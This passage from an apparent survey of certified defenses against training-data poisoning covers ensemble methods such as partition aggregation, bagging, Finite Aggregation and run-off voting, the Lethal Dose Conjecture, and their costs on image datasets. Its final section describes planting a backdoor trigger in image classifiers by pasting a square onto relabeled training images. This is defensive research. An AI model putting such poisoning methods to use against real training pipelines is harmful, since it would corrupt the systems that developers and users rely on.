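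Jia and colleagues compared bagging with earlier certificates on only the ones and sevens from MNIST, because the other methods train every model on the whole dataset. With 1,000 models and 50 images per model, bagging had a certified accuracy of 96.95% against 50 poisoned images. The other two methods, one based on differential privacy and one based on randomly flipping pixels and labels, had 0% against the same number of poisoned images, although Jia and colleagues had tuned them to have similar accuracy without poisoning. Part of the difference comes from converting units. The flipping method certifies a number of changed pixels and labels, which Jia and colleagues divided by 785, the number of values in one labeled image, to get a number of images.

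CIFAR-10 is harder. Each base model was a 20-layer network trained by default on 500 images (1% of the data). That sample size limits the certified radius to 69 altered images, even if the vote is unanimous and the probabilities are known exactly. Larger samples raised clean accuracy on both datasets, but certified accuracy fell faster as the poisoning budget grew.

Transfer learning improved the CIFAR-10 results substantially. Jia and colleagues extracted features from the CIFAR-10 images with a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Each base model then needed only 100 images. SS-DPA achieved a similar gain, but it certifies only against label flips. Because Jia and colleagues' features come from a separate dataset, their certificate still covers inserted and altered CIFAR-10 images, as long as the pretrained network has not been poisoned.

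### Random samples or disjoint shards

Random subsets and disjoint shards expose a similar share of the ensemble to poison when each model trains on the same amount of data. Levine and Feizi consider a case with 60,000 training examples, 50 labels per base model and 200 label flips. If each model's labels are a random subset, 15.4% of the models receive at least one flipped label. With 1,200 disjoint shards, at most 16.7% do, which happens when every flip lands in a different shard. Certifying a prediction requires a vote gap of twice this share, which is 0.308 for random subsets and 0.333 for disjoint shards.

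That advantage of 0.025 is small compared with the estimation error. In the 650-to-350 example, the confidence bounds reduced the gap by about 0.17. DPA has no such loss because its certificate concerns the models the developer actually trained, and their votes can be counted exactly. Randomized smoothing against manipulated test inputs, from which Levine and Feizi adapted DPA, can reduce the estimation error with little compute by running one model on many noisy copies of an input. With random samples of the training data, each additional vote requires training another model.

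| | Disjoint shards (DPA) | Random samples (bagging) |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Exact | Holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9% for the whole test set |
| Number of models | Training set size divided by shard size | Any number; more models tighten the estimate |
| Data per model | Shrinks as models are added | Chosen separately from the number of models |
| Cost of replacing one image | 2 | 1 |
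| Largest radius with 60,000 examples and 50 per model | 600 | 826, before estimation error |
| Attacker knows which examples each model gets | Allowed | Not allowed |

DPA counts each replaced image as two changes, while bagging counts it as one, because the new image enters exactly the samples that would have contained the old one. A radius of 100 therefore covers 100 replaced images in bagging but only 50 in DPA. Even so, Levine and Feizi note that their median certificates are larger than those of Jia and colleagues on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

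Bagging puts fewer constraints on training, though. Jia and colleagues allow the base learner to be random, so the label probabilities account for the nondeterminism of GPU training, and the developer doesn't need to sort the examples or fix any seeds.

Chen and colleagues show that certificates for random sampling depend heavily on the attacker not knowing the samples. They computed a certificate for a fixed, finite ensemble, assuming the worst possible choice of which training examples to poison. With 50 models trained on random samples of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images each, they could not certify any prediction against five poisoned examples. When the models were trained on disjoint parts of the same size, pointwise certificates at that budget covered more than half of the test set. The average image appears in one of the 50 random samples, but by chance about two dozen images appear in six or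 more, and an attacker who knows which ones can affect more than half of the models by poisoning five of them. Chen and colleagues propose hash bagging, which replaces the random draws with hash functions that limit how many models any one example can affect.

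## Ways to certify more from the same ensemble

The DPA certificate for a test input depends only on the vote counts for the winning class and the runner-up, which keeps the proof short but makes the certificate pessimistic. It assumes that every poisoned example turns a vote for the winner into a vote for the runner-up, even if few models could make that switch. It ignores how models that voted for other classes would rank these two. It allows the attacker the full poisoning budget for each test input separately, and it counts a model as lost as soon as one poisoned example enters its shard. Researchers have relaxed each of these assumptions. Some methods change only the calculation, while others require training many more models.

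### Giving each example to several models

Wang and colleagues relax the first assumption with Finite Aggregation, a method in which several models train on the same example. A hash function splits the training set into $kd$ parts, where $k$ is the number of shards in the DPA ensemble under comparison and $d$ is a number the developer chooses. Each part goes to $d$ of the $kd$ base models. The same $d$ random offsets apply to every part, and part $j$ goes to the models numbered $j$ plus each offset, wrapping around at $kd$. Every model receives $d$ parts, or $1/k$ of the data on average, so it is about as accurate as a DPA base model. With $d = 1$ the method is DPA.

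One poisoned example can now corrupt $d$ models instead of one, but there are $d$ times as many models, so it still reaches only $1/k$ of the votes. The radius grows because the attacker has to take those $d$ models as a group, and some of them were not voting for the winner anyway. Corrupting a model that voted for the winner $c$ closes the gap to a rival $c'$ by two votes. Corrupting one that voted for a third class closes it by one, and corrupting one that already voted for $c'$ achieves nothing. Let $v_c$ be the share of all models that vote for $c$, and $v_{c|j}$ the share among the $d$ models that train on part $j$. A poisoned example in part $j$ then reduces the lead $v_c - v_{c'}$ by at most

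$$\frac{1}{k}\left(1 + v_{c|j} - v_{c'|j}\right),$$

and the prediction survives $r$ insertions or deletions if, for every rival $c'$, the sum of the $r$ largest of these values is at most $v_c - v_{c'} - \mathbb{1}[c' < c]/(kd)$. DPA charges $2/k$ for every example, which is the most this expression can be.

Take the earlier vote of 33 for "dog", 12 for "cat" and five for other classes, where DPA certified a radius of 10. With $d = 32$ and the same vote shares, 1,600 models give 1,056 votes to "dog" and 384 to "cat". The lead is 672 votes, and since "cat" wins ties, the prediction holds as long as the lead shrinks by at most 671. If every group of 32 models had these vote shares, each poisoned example would reduce the lead by about 45 votes and the radius would be 14. But the attacker will choose the groups that favor "dog" most. If each of those groups gives 28 votes to "dog", two to "cat"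 and two to other classes, each poisoned example reduces the lead by 58 votes and the radius is 11.

On CIFAR-10 with 50 shards and $d = 32$, the new certificate gave 37.92% of test images a radius that was larger, by an average of 1.18, than the DPA formula gave on the same models. Certified accuracy against 10 insertions or deletions rose from 46.44% to 50.31%, and clean accuracy stayed at about 70%. The largest gains were 3.05 points on MNIST and 4.77 points on the GTSRB traffic signs.

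The benefit nearly disappears at large budgets. Against 20 changes, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose only from 19.36% to 19.93%. The figure of about 34% for DPA at this budget comes from an ensemble with 250 shards. A radius of 20 out of a possible 25 requires a nearly unanimous vote. Nearly every group of 32 models is then unanimous too, so having to take models in groups hardly hinders the attacker.

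Finite Aggregation requires $d$ times as much training as DPA and $d$ times as many models for each prediction. As $d$ grows without limit, it becomes a vote over independent random subsets of the training data, which is close to bagging. Wang and colleagues prove a version of their certificate for this limit that uses the votes of models trained on a particular example, whereas the bagging certificate uses only the overall vote shares. They suggest this difference may partly explain why DPA typically works better than random sampling. In their comparison on CIFAR-10, random sampling certified less than 40% of test images against 10 poisoned examples and less than 25% against 20.

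### A second round between the top two classes

Many base models vote for neither of the two leading classes, and a plain vote ignores what they have learned about those two. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses this information by adding a second round. In the first round, each model votes for its top class as usual. In the second, each model votes for whichever of the two leading classes its output layer scores higher. The method needs no additional training.

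Suppose 50 models give 20 votes to "dog", 14 to "cat" and two to each of the other eight classes. DPA certifies a radius of 2, since three corrupted models could produce a tie at 17, which "cat" wins. In a run-off, each of the 16 models that voted for other classes counts toward whichever of "dog" and "cat" it scores higher. If 11 of them score "dog" higher and five score "cat" higher, "dog" wins by 31 to 19. The attacker now needs to corrupt six models to reach a tie at 25, so "dog" still beats "cat" if five are corrupted.

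The certificate must also cover the attacker's other ways to win. To elect a third class such as "bird", the attacker has to get it past "cat" in the first round and then past "dog" in the run-off. The first step alone takes at least six models here, and it involves taking votes away from the runner-up. The attacker could instead eliminate "dog" in the first round by lifting two other classes above it, which takes nine models. The easiest route takes six models, so the radius is 5.

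Calculating the cost of eliminating the winner is harder because the attacker has to divide the effort between two rivals. Let the winner lead them by $i$ and $j$ votes, with an adjustment for ties. Switching a model from the winner to one of the rivals closes that gap by two and the other by one. The minimum number of corrupted models is therefore

$$D(i,j) = 1 + \min\{D(i-1,\,j-2),\; D(i-2,\,j-1)\},$$

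and when either lead is at most 1, it is half the larger lead, rounded up. A computer can fill in this table quickly, starting from small leads. The same approach doesn't work for Finite Aggregation, where the attacker corrupts models in fixed groups. There, Rezaei and colleagues bound the cost through the sum of the two leads, which one corrupted model can reduce by at most three.

A model's scores for the classes it did not pick are less reliable than its top choice, so the run-off slightly lowers clean accuracy and sometimes certified accuracy at small budgets. At larger budgets it raises certified accuracy by up to 3 to 4 points, and slightly more in a few settings. With 250 shards on CIFAR-10, the run-off raised DPA's certified accuracy against 40 changes from 18.99% to 23.16%. Training took about 3 hours on one GPU, while Finite Aggregation with $d = 16$ took 47.3 hours and certified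 21.99%.

The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with $k = 50$. It includes boosted DPA, a variant that an anonymous reviewer of the paper suggested. Boosted DPA trains $d$ models with different seeds on each shard and averages their scores, so each shard still casts one vote.

| Method | Training cost relative to DPA | 5 changes | 10 changes | 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 1 | 58.07% | 46.44% | 19.36% |
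| DPA with run-off | 1 | 59.80% | 49.09% | 21.30% |
| Finite Aggregation | 16 | 60.55% | 48.85% | 19.90% |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off | 16 | 61.71% | 51.18% | 22.08% |
| Boosted DPA | 16 | 61.00% | 50.94% | 25.97% |
| Boosted DPA with run-off | 16 | 61.87% | 52.71% | 27.47% |
| Finite Aggregation | 32 | 61.31% | 50.31% | 19.93% |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off | 32 | 62.56% | 52.55% | 21.97% |
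| Boosted DPA | 32 | 65.77% | 60.89% | 46.95% |
| Boosted DPA with run-off | 32 | 65.99% | 61.51% | 47.61% |

Rezaei and colleagues also report that boosted DPA with a run-off has higher certified accuracy at large budgets than the previous state of the art, Finite Aggregation with a plain vote, for the same amount of training computation. The gains were 12.84 points on MNIST against 500 changes, 13.79 on GTSRB against 22, and 27.68 on CIFAR-10 against 20. Most of the improvement comes from the boosting. Adding the run-off to boosted DPA at the same budgets gained 3.49, 0.72 and 0.66 points, respectively.

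The 27-point gain on CIFAR-10 also depends on the number of models per shard. Going from 16 to 32 raised the certified accuracy of boosted DPA against 20 changes by 21 points, while the same step on GTSRB raised it by less than one point at every budget tested. Averaging a few more models that differ only in their seeds would not normally help as much as it did on CIFAR-10, so the 27-point gain probably isn't typical. With 16 models per shard, the gain over Finite Aggregation against 20 changes was 7.57 points.

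### One budget for the whole test set

Finite Aggregation and the run-off both enlarge the radius of individual predictions. A collective certificate instead bounds how many predictions one poisoned dataset can change, without changing those radii. For example, suppose an ensemble of three models correctly classifies three test inputs as "dog", each by two votes to one.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
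|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | dog | dog | cat |
| Input B | cat | dog | dog |
| Input C | dog | cat | dog |

One corrupted model can change any of these predictions, so a pointwise certificate guarantees none of them against a single poisoned example. But an attacker who corrupts model 1 changes only the predictions on inputs A and C, because model 1 was already voting "cat" on input B. Corrupting model 2 changes A and B, and corrupting model 3 changes B and C. At least one of the three predictions therefore stays correct against any single poisoned example. With two poisoned examples, the attacker can corrupt two models and change all three predictions, so certifying them together guarantees no more than certifying each one separately.

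Chen and colleagues turn this reasoning into an integer program, an optimization problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Let $A_g$ be 1 if the attacker corrupts model $g$ and 0 otherwise. For each test input $x_j$ with winning class $\hat{y}_j$, the votes after the attack are at worst

$$\overline{V}_j(\hat{y}_j) = V_j(\hat{y}_j) - \sum_g A_g\, \mathbb{1}[f_g(x_j) = \hat{y}_j], \qquad \overline{V}_j(y) = V_j(y) + \sum_g A_g\, \mathbb{1}[f_g(x_j) \neq y],$$

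where $V_j$ counts the original votes and $f_g(x_j)$ is the vote of model $g$. For disjoint shards and a budget of $r$ insertions or deletions, the program chooses the $A_g$ with $\sum_g A_g \le r$ that let a rival overtake the winner on as many inputs as possible. The certificate covers all the other predictions. To get certified accuracy, the program considers only the inputs that the ensemble classified correctly.

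This problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time. Chen and colleagues drop the inputs whose lead is too large for the attacker to overturn within the budget, then solve the rest in groups. Grouping loosens the bound because the attacker can choose different models for each group. With groups of one input, the bound is the pointwise certificate. Larger groups give tighter bounds but take longer to solve.

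When solving time is limited, grouping can work better than attempting the whole problem. For 50 models trained on disjoint parts of CIFAR-10 and a budget of 10, the pointwise count guaranteed 4,705 correct predictions out of 10,000. The solver guaranteed 4,848 on the full test set, with a time limit of two seconds per input, and 5,113 on groups. The method changes neither the models nor their predictions, so the gain of about four percentage points requires only extra solving time.

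The collective certificate helps less at larger budgets. On a two-class electricity dataset with 20 models, the pointwise count showed that one insertion or deletion could change at most 142 of 10,000 predictions. The exact collective certificate lowered that bound to 85, a 40% reduction, but at a budget of five the reduction was only 24%. At larger budgets the attacker has many more sets of models to choose from, and one of them is likely to overturn most of the vulnerable predictions together. The collective certificate also adds less to Finite Aggregation than to DPA. At a budget of one change on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues found that it raised DPA's certified accuracy from 67.85% to 68.79%, but Finite Aggregation's with $d = 32$ only from 68.92% to 69.34%.

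Chen and colleagues propose hash bagging in place of random samples. It lets the developer choose the number of models and the amount of data per model separately. For example, to train 100 models on CIFAR-10 with about 1,000 of the 50,000 images each, a developer can use one hash function to divide the images among 50 models and a second to divide the same images among another 50. An inserted or deleted image can then affect at most one model per hash function, or two of the 100.

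On 35,211 bank records, with 20 models each trained on 5% of the data, bagging with random samples had no certified accuracy at a budget of two. Hash bagging had 7,403 of 10,000 predictions certified correct by the pointwise count and 7,464 by the collective one. Without poisoning, the two kinds of ensemble were about equally accurate. Compared with DPA, though, hash bagging mainly offers flexibility. Chen and colleagues found that its certified robustness peaked when the number of models times the size of each training subset equaled the size of the dataset, which makes the subsets disjoint. When the product is larger, each image is used to train more than one model and robustness declines slightly.

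### Counting the flips needed inside each model

All of these certificates still assume that one poisoned example in a model's training data lets the attacker control its vote. For label flips, Mohgaonkar and colleagues avoid this assumption with the method described earlier, which they call EnsembleCert. It finds the smallest set of flips across all shards that changes the ensemble's prediction, and the certified radius is one less than the size of that set.

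Suppose ten models vote 7 to 3 for "dog" over "cat". Counting votes gives a radius of 1. Now suppose each "dog" model needs 60 flips to switch to "cat", 25 to switch to "deer" and more for any other class, while no "cat" model switches with fewer than 25. The attacker could tie "cat" with "dog" by moving two models from "dog" to "cat", which takes 120 flips. Moving four models from "dog" to "deer" takes only 100, and "deer" then wins with four votes to three each for "dog" and "cat". The attack succeeds if the prediction changes to any other class, so the radius is 99.

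This example also shows why the calculation is fast. Finding the least poisoning that makes a chosen class win outright is a hard combinatorial problem, because that class has to beat every other class. Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that it is enough to find the least poisoning that puts some class ahead of the original winner. If a different class ends up with the most votes, then electing that class takes no more poisoning. This reduces the task to a form of the knapsack problem. For each shard, the attacker can leave the vote alone, move it to the rival, or move it to whichever class requires the least poisoning, and has to close the gap with the least poisoning in total. The computing time grows with the square of the number of shards, multiplied by the number of classes.

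On CIFAR-10, the median radius was 219 flips with ten shards, 26.5% higher than the 173 flips with 1,000 shards. The difference was larger on MNIST, where the median was 356 flips with 12 shards and 82 with 1,200. These results come from strongly regularized models, in which training penalizes large weights and so limits the influence of any single label. With weak regularization, the median instead grew with the number of shards. For another type of base model, equivalent to a support vector machine, the median on CIFAR-10 stayed about the same as the number of shards grew, until the shards were so small that one flip could change a model's vote. At that point, EnsembleCert and the ordinary vote count give the same radius.

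These comparisons hold the type of base model fixed. Levine and Feizi's SS-DPA, with 1,000 linear classifiers on features from the same pretrained network, had a median radius of 392 flips over the whole test set. Mohgaonkar and colleagues' median was 219, even though they excluded misclassified images. Their result therefore doesn't show that ten shards can match the best ensemble of 1,000.

EnsembleCert also needs a way to certify each base model, which restricts the choice of model. The main results are for infinitely wide networks. On CIFAR-10 these had one hidden layer and no nonlinear activation, so they were in effect linear models on fixed features. For finite networks, Mohgaonkar and colleagues used an existing method that bounds how far the weights can move during training. EnsembleCert still improved on the vote count when the number of shards was small or moderate, but they describe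 the method's bounds as overly loose, especially for tasks with many classes. They presented the work at a trustworthy AI workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, and workshop papers usually receive lighter review than main conference papers.

### Limiting when the poison arrives

A certificate that limits only the number of poisoned examples offers little protection against an attacker who can easily produce many. In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023), Wang and Feizi instead limit how long before training the attack began (its earliness) or how long it lasted (its duration), assuming that each training example has a trustworthy timestamp. Their defense, Temporal Aggregation, takes a vote over models trained on data from different periods. If each model trains on one month of data, an attack that runs from mid-March to mid-April can corrupt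 only the March and April models, however many examples it contains. The vote-gap argument certifies a prediction against any attack that starts late enough or is short enough. The guarantee fails if the attacker can backdate examples or keep poisoning the data for long enough.

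## How much poison any defense can tolerate, and what it costs in accuracy

Even the refined ensembles certify CIFAR-10 predictions against only a few dozen changes to 50,000 training images. Better methods might raise that number a lot, or the task itself might not allow much more. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that if the most data-efficient learner for a task needs $n$ clean examples to predict accurately, no defense can tolerate more than on the order of $N/n$ poisoned examples in a training set of $N$.

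If the learner needs 1,000 examples and the training set has 50,000, the limit is on the order of 50 poisoned examples. Intuitively, a random sample of 1,000 then contains one poisoned example on average, so the developer can no longer expect to draw a clean sample that is large enough.

### The statement and the attacker it assumes

The conjecture concerns one test input $x_0$ at a time. Let $y_0$ be its most likely true label, and let $n$ be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner predicts $y_0$ with probability at least $\tau$, a constant such as 0.9. Then for every training set size $N$ and every learner $f$, there should be an attack $T$ with

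$$\Pr[f_{T(D_N)}(x_0) = y_0] \le \frac{1}{|Y|} \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}\,|T(D_N) \ominus D_N| \le \Theta\left(\frac{1}{n}\right) N,$$

where $D_N$ is a clean training set of $N$ examples, $|Y|$ is the number of classes and $\Theta(1/n)$ stands for a constant multiple of $1/n$. In words, the attack makes the learner no better than a random guess on $x_0$, and the average number of changes it needs is of the order of $N/n$.

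This attacker knows the distribution of the clean data, can delete examples as well as insert them, and can tailor the attack to the learner. Someone who can only upload files for a web crawler to collect has much less power, so a defense may tolerate more of their poison than the conjecture allows.

The statement covers each input separately, so some inputs should be harder to poison than others. Models usually learn to recognize a handwritten 1 from fewer examples than an 8, which can look like a 9, so flipping the prediction for the 1 should take more poison.

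Wang and colleagues also have to exclude learners that ignore the training data, because poison cannot affect them. They do this by defining a set of plausible learners for each task.

### A case with a proof

The simplest task for which they prove the conjecture is bijection uncovering, where the learner must match $k$ possible inputs to $k$ classes, with each input belonging to a different class. An image classification problem reduces to this task when a perfect feature extractor has already grouped the images by class and only the names of the groups are missing. A plausible learner here treats labels symmetrically, so swapping two labels throughout the training data also swaps them in the learner's predictions.

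The first half of the proof shows how much clean data the learner needs. Pick any other class $y_1$. If neither $y_0$ nor $y_1$ appears in the training set, nothing in the data distinguishes them, so the learner gives $x_0$ the right label at most half the time. The probability that both are missing from $n$ examples is $(1 - 2/k)^n$, and therefore

$$\Pr[f_{D_n}(x_0) = y_0] \le 1 - \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{2}{k}\right)^n.$$

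To be right 90% of the time, the learner needs at least 8 examples with 10 classes and at least 80 with 100 classes.

The second half is the attack. If the learner does better than a random guess on $x_0$ after clean training, it predicts some other class $y_1$ for $x_0$ at most $1/k$ of the time. The attacker swaps the labels $y_0$ and $y_1$ throughout the training set. By symmetry, the learner now predicts $y_0$ only as often as it used to predict $y_1$, which is no better than guessing. The swap relabels about $2N/k$ examples. With 50,000 training examples, that is 10,000 for 10 classes and 1,000 for 100 classes. With ten times as many classes, the learner needs ten times as much clean data and the attacker needs a tenth as much poison, as the conjecture predicts.

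Wang and colleagues also analyze the opposite extreme, in which $m$ inputs have unrelated labels and the learner can only memorize them. The learner needs on the order of $m$ examples, and the attacker only has to delete the roughly $N/m$ copies of $x_0$.

### The argument from similar distributions

A more general argument uses the total variation distance $\delta(U, V)$, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions $U$ and $V$ assign to the same event. Suppose either distribution could plausibly describe the clean data, but they require different predictions at $x_0$. To predict correctly, the learner must in effect determine from its training set which distribution is the true one.

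The coupling lemma lets us draw examples in pairs $(u, v)$, where $u$ follows $U$, $v$ follows $V$, and the two differ with probability $\delta(U, V)$. Across $n$ pairs, the chance that any pair differs is at most $n\,\delta(U, V)$. If no pair differs, the two training sets are identical and the learner cannot tell them apart. So the learner needs at least $\tau / \delta(U, V)$ examples to tell $U$ from $V$ with an advantage of $\tau$.

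The attacker can replace each clean example $u$ with its partner $v$ from the same pairs. Most partners are identical, so this changes only $\delta(U, V)\,N$ examples on average. The result has the same distribution as clean data from $V$, so no learner can detect the substitution. If $\delta(U, V) = 0.01$, a learner needs at least 50 examples for an advantage of 0.5, and an attacker needs to replace about 500 of 50,000. Wang and colleagues use this argument for classes whose inputs follow Gaussian distributions around different centers.

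The argument doesn't prove the conjecture in general, because it gives only a lower bound on how many clean examples a learner needs. If the training labels for a single input are right 51% of the time, a learner needs about 4,100 clean examples to identify the majority label with 90% probability, so with 100,000 examples $N/n$ is about 24. But a developer who takes the majority over all 100,000 labels can tolerate nearly 1,000 altered ones, because about 51,000 are right to begin with. The ratio of this tolerance to $N/n$ grows without limit as the split gets closer to even, so the conjecture can't hold with one fixed constant for tasks this noisy. It is more plausible for tasks where nearly all clean labels agree, like the two above.

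Similar theorems exist for the worst case over distributions. Gao and colleagues had already shown that an attacker whose budget grows in proportion to the training set can potentially drive the expected error to one. In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) worked out how error depends on the fraction $\eta$ of examples that the attacker may replace after seeing the test input. Their result for two-class tasks depends on the VC dimension $d$ of a family of classification rules, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. If some rule in the family fits the clean data perfectly, the best achievable error is of order $d\eta$.

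A learner that splits the data and takes a vote, much like DPA, achieves this rate, and no learner can beat it by more than a constant factor on the hardest distributions. Learning to an error of $\varepsilon$ from clean data takes about $d/\varepsilon$ examples, so the largest tolerable fraction of poison is again about $1/n$.

*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) proved that when no rule fits the data perfectly, the best achievable excess error over the best rule is about $\sqrt{d\eta}$, up to logarithmic factors. Without poison it is about $\sqrt{d/n}$, so the tolerable poisoned fraction $\eta$ is again about $1/n$. Only learners that randomize can reach this rate. A deterministic learner has to switch its answer at some exact composition of the training set, and when the clean data lies near that point, an attacker who knows the true label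 can make the learner answer wrongly with very few changes.

These limits apply to the hardest distribution, where the labels are close to evenly split, so they don't rule out the majority vote in the 51% example. The conjecture goes further by setting a limit for each task and each input, a limit that has been proved only in special cases.

### Turning data efficiency into robustness

If the conjecture is right for a task, DPA is near optimal. The developer can use $N/n$ shards, so that each base model gets the $n$ examples it needs. If the correct class leads by a fraction $m$ of the votes, the certified radius is about $(m/2)(N/n)$, the same order as the limit. With 50,000 examples, 1,000 per shard and a lead of 0.4, the radius is 10, and the limit is on the order of 50. The same holds for Finite Aggregation.

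"Near optimal" means within a constant factor, so large improvements are still possible in practice. Run-off elections and boosted DPA improve the radius without contradicting the conjecture. The result also depends on using the most data-efficient learner, and nobody knows which learner that is for photographs. But it suggests that developers can get stronger certificates by improving ordinary data efficiency.

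Wang and colleagues tested this by training the base models longer, with smaller batches and with AutoAugment, a set of published recipes for randomly distorting training images. On CIFAR-10, a base model then needed half as much data to match the accuracy of Levine and Feizi's, and on GTSRB it needed between a quarter and a third. This let them split the training data into more shards while keeping each base model about as accurate. At a similar certified accuracy, DPA then tolerated roughly twice as many poisoned examples on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on GTSRB.

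The improved base models trained for 600 passes over their data on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on GTSRB, compared with 200 before, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the longer schedule from that of the distortions. The certificate would fail if the developer tuned the recipe on the collected data, because one poisoned image could then influence every base model. On CIFAR-10, a recipe made for ImageNet worked about as well as the one made for CIFAR-10, so the gain doesn't seem to depend on tuning to the same dataset.

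The conjecture also implies that a defense much stronger than DPA should yield a more data-efficient learner, and Wang and colleagues derived one from a nearest-neighbor defense.

### Attacks on the whole test set

An indiscriminate attack tries to raise the error on all inputs with one poisoned dataset. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* that the conjecture overstates the power of such attacks. Wang and colleagues suggest extending the conjecture from single inputs to a whole distribution by calculating how much poison can be tolerated for each input and then summarizing those amounts. Like pointwise certified accuracy, this assumes that the attacker can poison the data separately for each input, although poison that works against one input may do nothing against another.

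Suya and colleagues add that many attackers can insert examples but not alter or delete existing ones. They also note that $n$ is usually unknown and that the constants hidden in $\Theta(N/n)$ can matter a lot.

They illustrate the gap with CIFAR-10. DPA with 500 of the improved base models certifies no predictions against 250 changes (0.5% of the training set). Yet the best known indiscriminate attack, using 3% poison against a single undefended network, lowers accuracy only from 95% to 81%. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because an ensemble of 500 models can never certify a radius above 250, so it is almost certain to certify nothing at that budget. A better attack could also push accuracy below 81%. Still, Suya and colleagues think it unlikely that an unknown attack could bring accuracy to 0% with 0.5% poison, and the existing evidence supports that view.

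They also found that vulnerability varies greatly across datasets. With 3% poison, the best attacks raised the error of a linear classifier by less than 4 percentage points on pairs of handwritten digits, by about 9 on Dogfish, and by more than 30 on the Enron email dataset. Poison does little damage when the classes lie far apart, points within each class vary little, and the permitted inputs give the attacker little influence over the decision boundary.

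The range of values that poisoned examples can take affects how much damage they do, even when the clean data stays the same. When Suya and colleagues let poisoned digits have pixel values up to three times the normal maximum, the added error doubled from 2.2 to 4.4 percentage points. The number of clean examples that a learner needs, $n$, did not change, so $n$ alone doesn't determine how badly an attack damages this classifier. This result is compatible with the conjecture, because the conjecture limits what the best possible defense can achieve and this classifier had no defense. A developer could reject images with impossible pixel values.

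### A million images in a thousand classes

A larger dataset should allow more shards, but a harder task also needs more examples per shard. Wang and Feizi tested DPA on ImageNet64×64, a version of ImageNet with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes and every image reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Top-1 accuracy in the table is the share of 50,000 validation images for which the first guess is right. Top-100 accuracy is the share for which the true class is among the best 100 guesses. The last column is the upper limit on the radius.

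| Models | Total training time | Time to classify 50,000 images | Top-1 accuracy | Top-100 accuracy | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no defense) | 5.3 hours | 14.8 s | 52.53% | 97.03% | 0 |
| 3 | 3.7 hours | 28.9 s | 35.92% | 92.70% | 1 |
| 4 | 3.3 hours | 32.1 s | 32.06% | 91.95% | 2 |
| 7 | 3.0 hours | 47.2 s | 25.96% | 88.72% | 3 |
| 9 | 2.9 hours | 58.9 s | 23.57% | 86.85% | 4 |
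| 16 | 2.9 hours | 119.4 s | 18.29% | 83.17% | 8 |

Using sixteen models reduces top-1 accuracy by about two thirds, and the resulting certificate can cover at most eight insertions or deletions among 1.28 million images.

The base models' smaller size explains little of the lost accuracy. With four shards, they were half as wide as the undefended network. A single network of that width trained on all the data reached 50.72%, while the base models, each trained on a quarter of the data, averaged 24.02%. All the models trained for 20 passes over their data, so the base models also took far fewer training steps, and a longer schedule might recover some of the accuracy.

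Wang and Feizi use the base models' accuracy to estimate the largest number of shards that preserves accuracy on a task. Their estimate, the data-to-complexity ratio, is the size of the dataset divided by the number of examples a model needs to come close to the target accuracy, which is again $N/n$. The developer can find it by training single models on small fractions of the data. This takes little time; with 16 shards, training one model took about 0.2 hours.

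The estimate assumes that an ensemble is not much more accurate than its members, which is somewhat pessimistic. For a target of 90% top-100 accuracy, the ratio is between three and four, since one model trained on a third of the data reached 90.92% and one trained on a quarter reached 85.71%. The ensembles stayed above 90% with four models and fell below it with seven. For top-1 accuracy near 50%, even three shards are too many. The assumption fails badly on MNIST, where Levine and Feizi's ensemble was far more accurate than its members.

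### What the ensemble costs to run

Voting ensembles require training and running every base model, and they may need thousands of times more data than a single classifier, according to *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024). Wang and Feizi reduce the computation by using smaller base models, since each has less data to learn from.

Square-root width scaling divides the width of every layer by $\sqrt{k}$ for an ensemble of $k$ models. In most layers of an image network, computation is proportional to the number of input channels times the number of output channels, so it grows with the square of the width. A model $\sqrt{k}$ times narrower needs about $1/k$ as much computation per image, so all $k$ models together need about as much as one full-width model. The 16-model ensemble used a width of 32 instead of 128.

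During training, each image goes through only one of these narrow models, so the total time should fall as shards are added. It fell from 5.3 hours to 2.9, much less than sixteenfold. The computation in the first layer and in the final layer, which produces 1,000 class scores, shrinks only in proportion to the width, so these layers take a larger share of the time as the network narrows.

Prediction, which uses all the models, took 8 times as long with 16 models as with the single network, or 5.7 times with larger batches. That is less than the factor of 16 for full-size models, and Wang and Feizi expect the overhead to shrink for wider networks or tasks with fewer classes. Narrowing the models doesn't reduce the need for data, though, and the shortage of data was the larger problem on this dataset.

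### Protection beyond the certified radius

DPA can also weaken attacks larger than its certificate covers. Wang and Feizi planted a simple backdoor by pasting a black square in the middle of randomly chosen training images and relabeling them as class 0. They then pasted the same square on every validation image and counted how many the model assigned to class 0.

| Poisoned images | 16×16 square, single model | 16×16 square, 16 models | 1×1 square, single model | 1×1 square, 16 models |
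|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 70.27% | 22.51% | 0.12% | 0.24% |
| 64 | 85.22% | 56.71% | 0.13% | 0.22% |
| 128 | 95.04% | 83.50% | 0.12% | 0.23% |
| 384 | 98.27% | 97.25% | 0.52% | 0.20% |
| 1,281 | 99.49% | 99.00% | 67.36% | 0.35% |
| 3,843 | 99.76% | 99.61% | 80.89% | 2.13% |

A base model may need several poisoned images before it learns the trigger, but this alone doesn't explain why the ensemble resists the backdoor better than one model. Random assignment gives each shard about the same percentage of poison as the full dataset, so if only the percentage mattered, every base model would be as easy to backdoor as the single network.

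Wang and Feizi attribute the difference to "poisoning overfitting", in which an attack with a fixed percentage of poison becomes less successful as the training set shrinks. With 32 poisoned images and 16 shards, each model gets about two of them. A model can memorize those two without learning that the black square means class 0 on other images.

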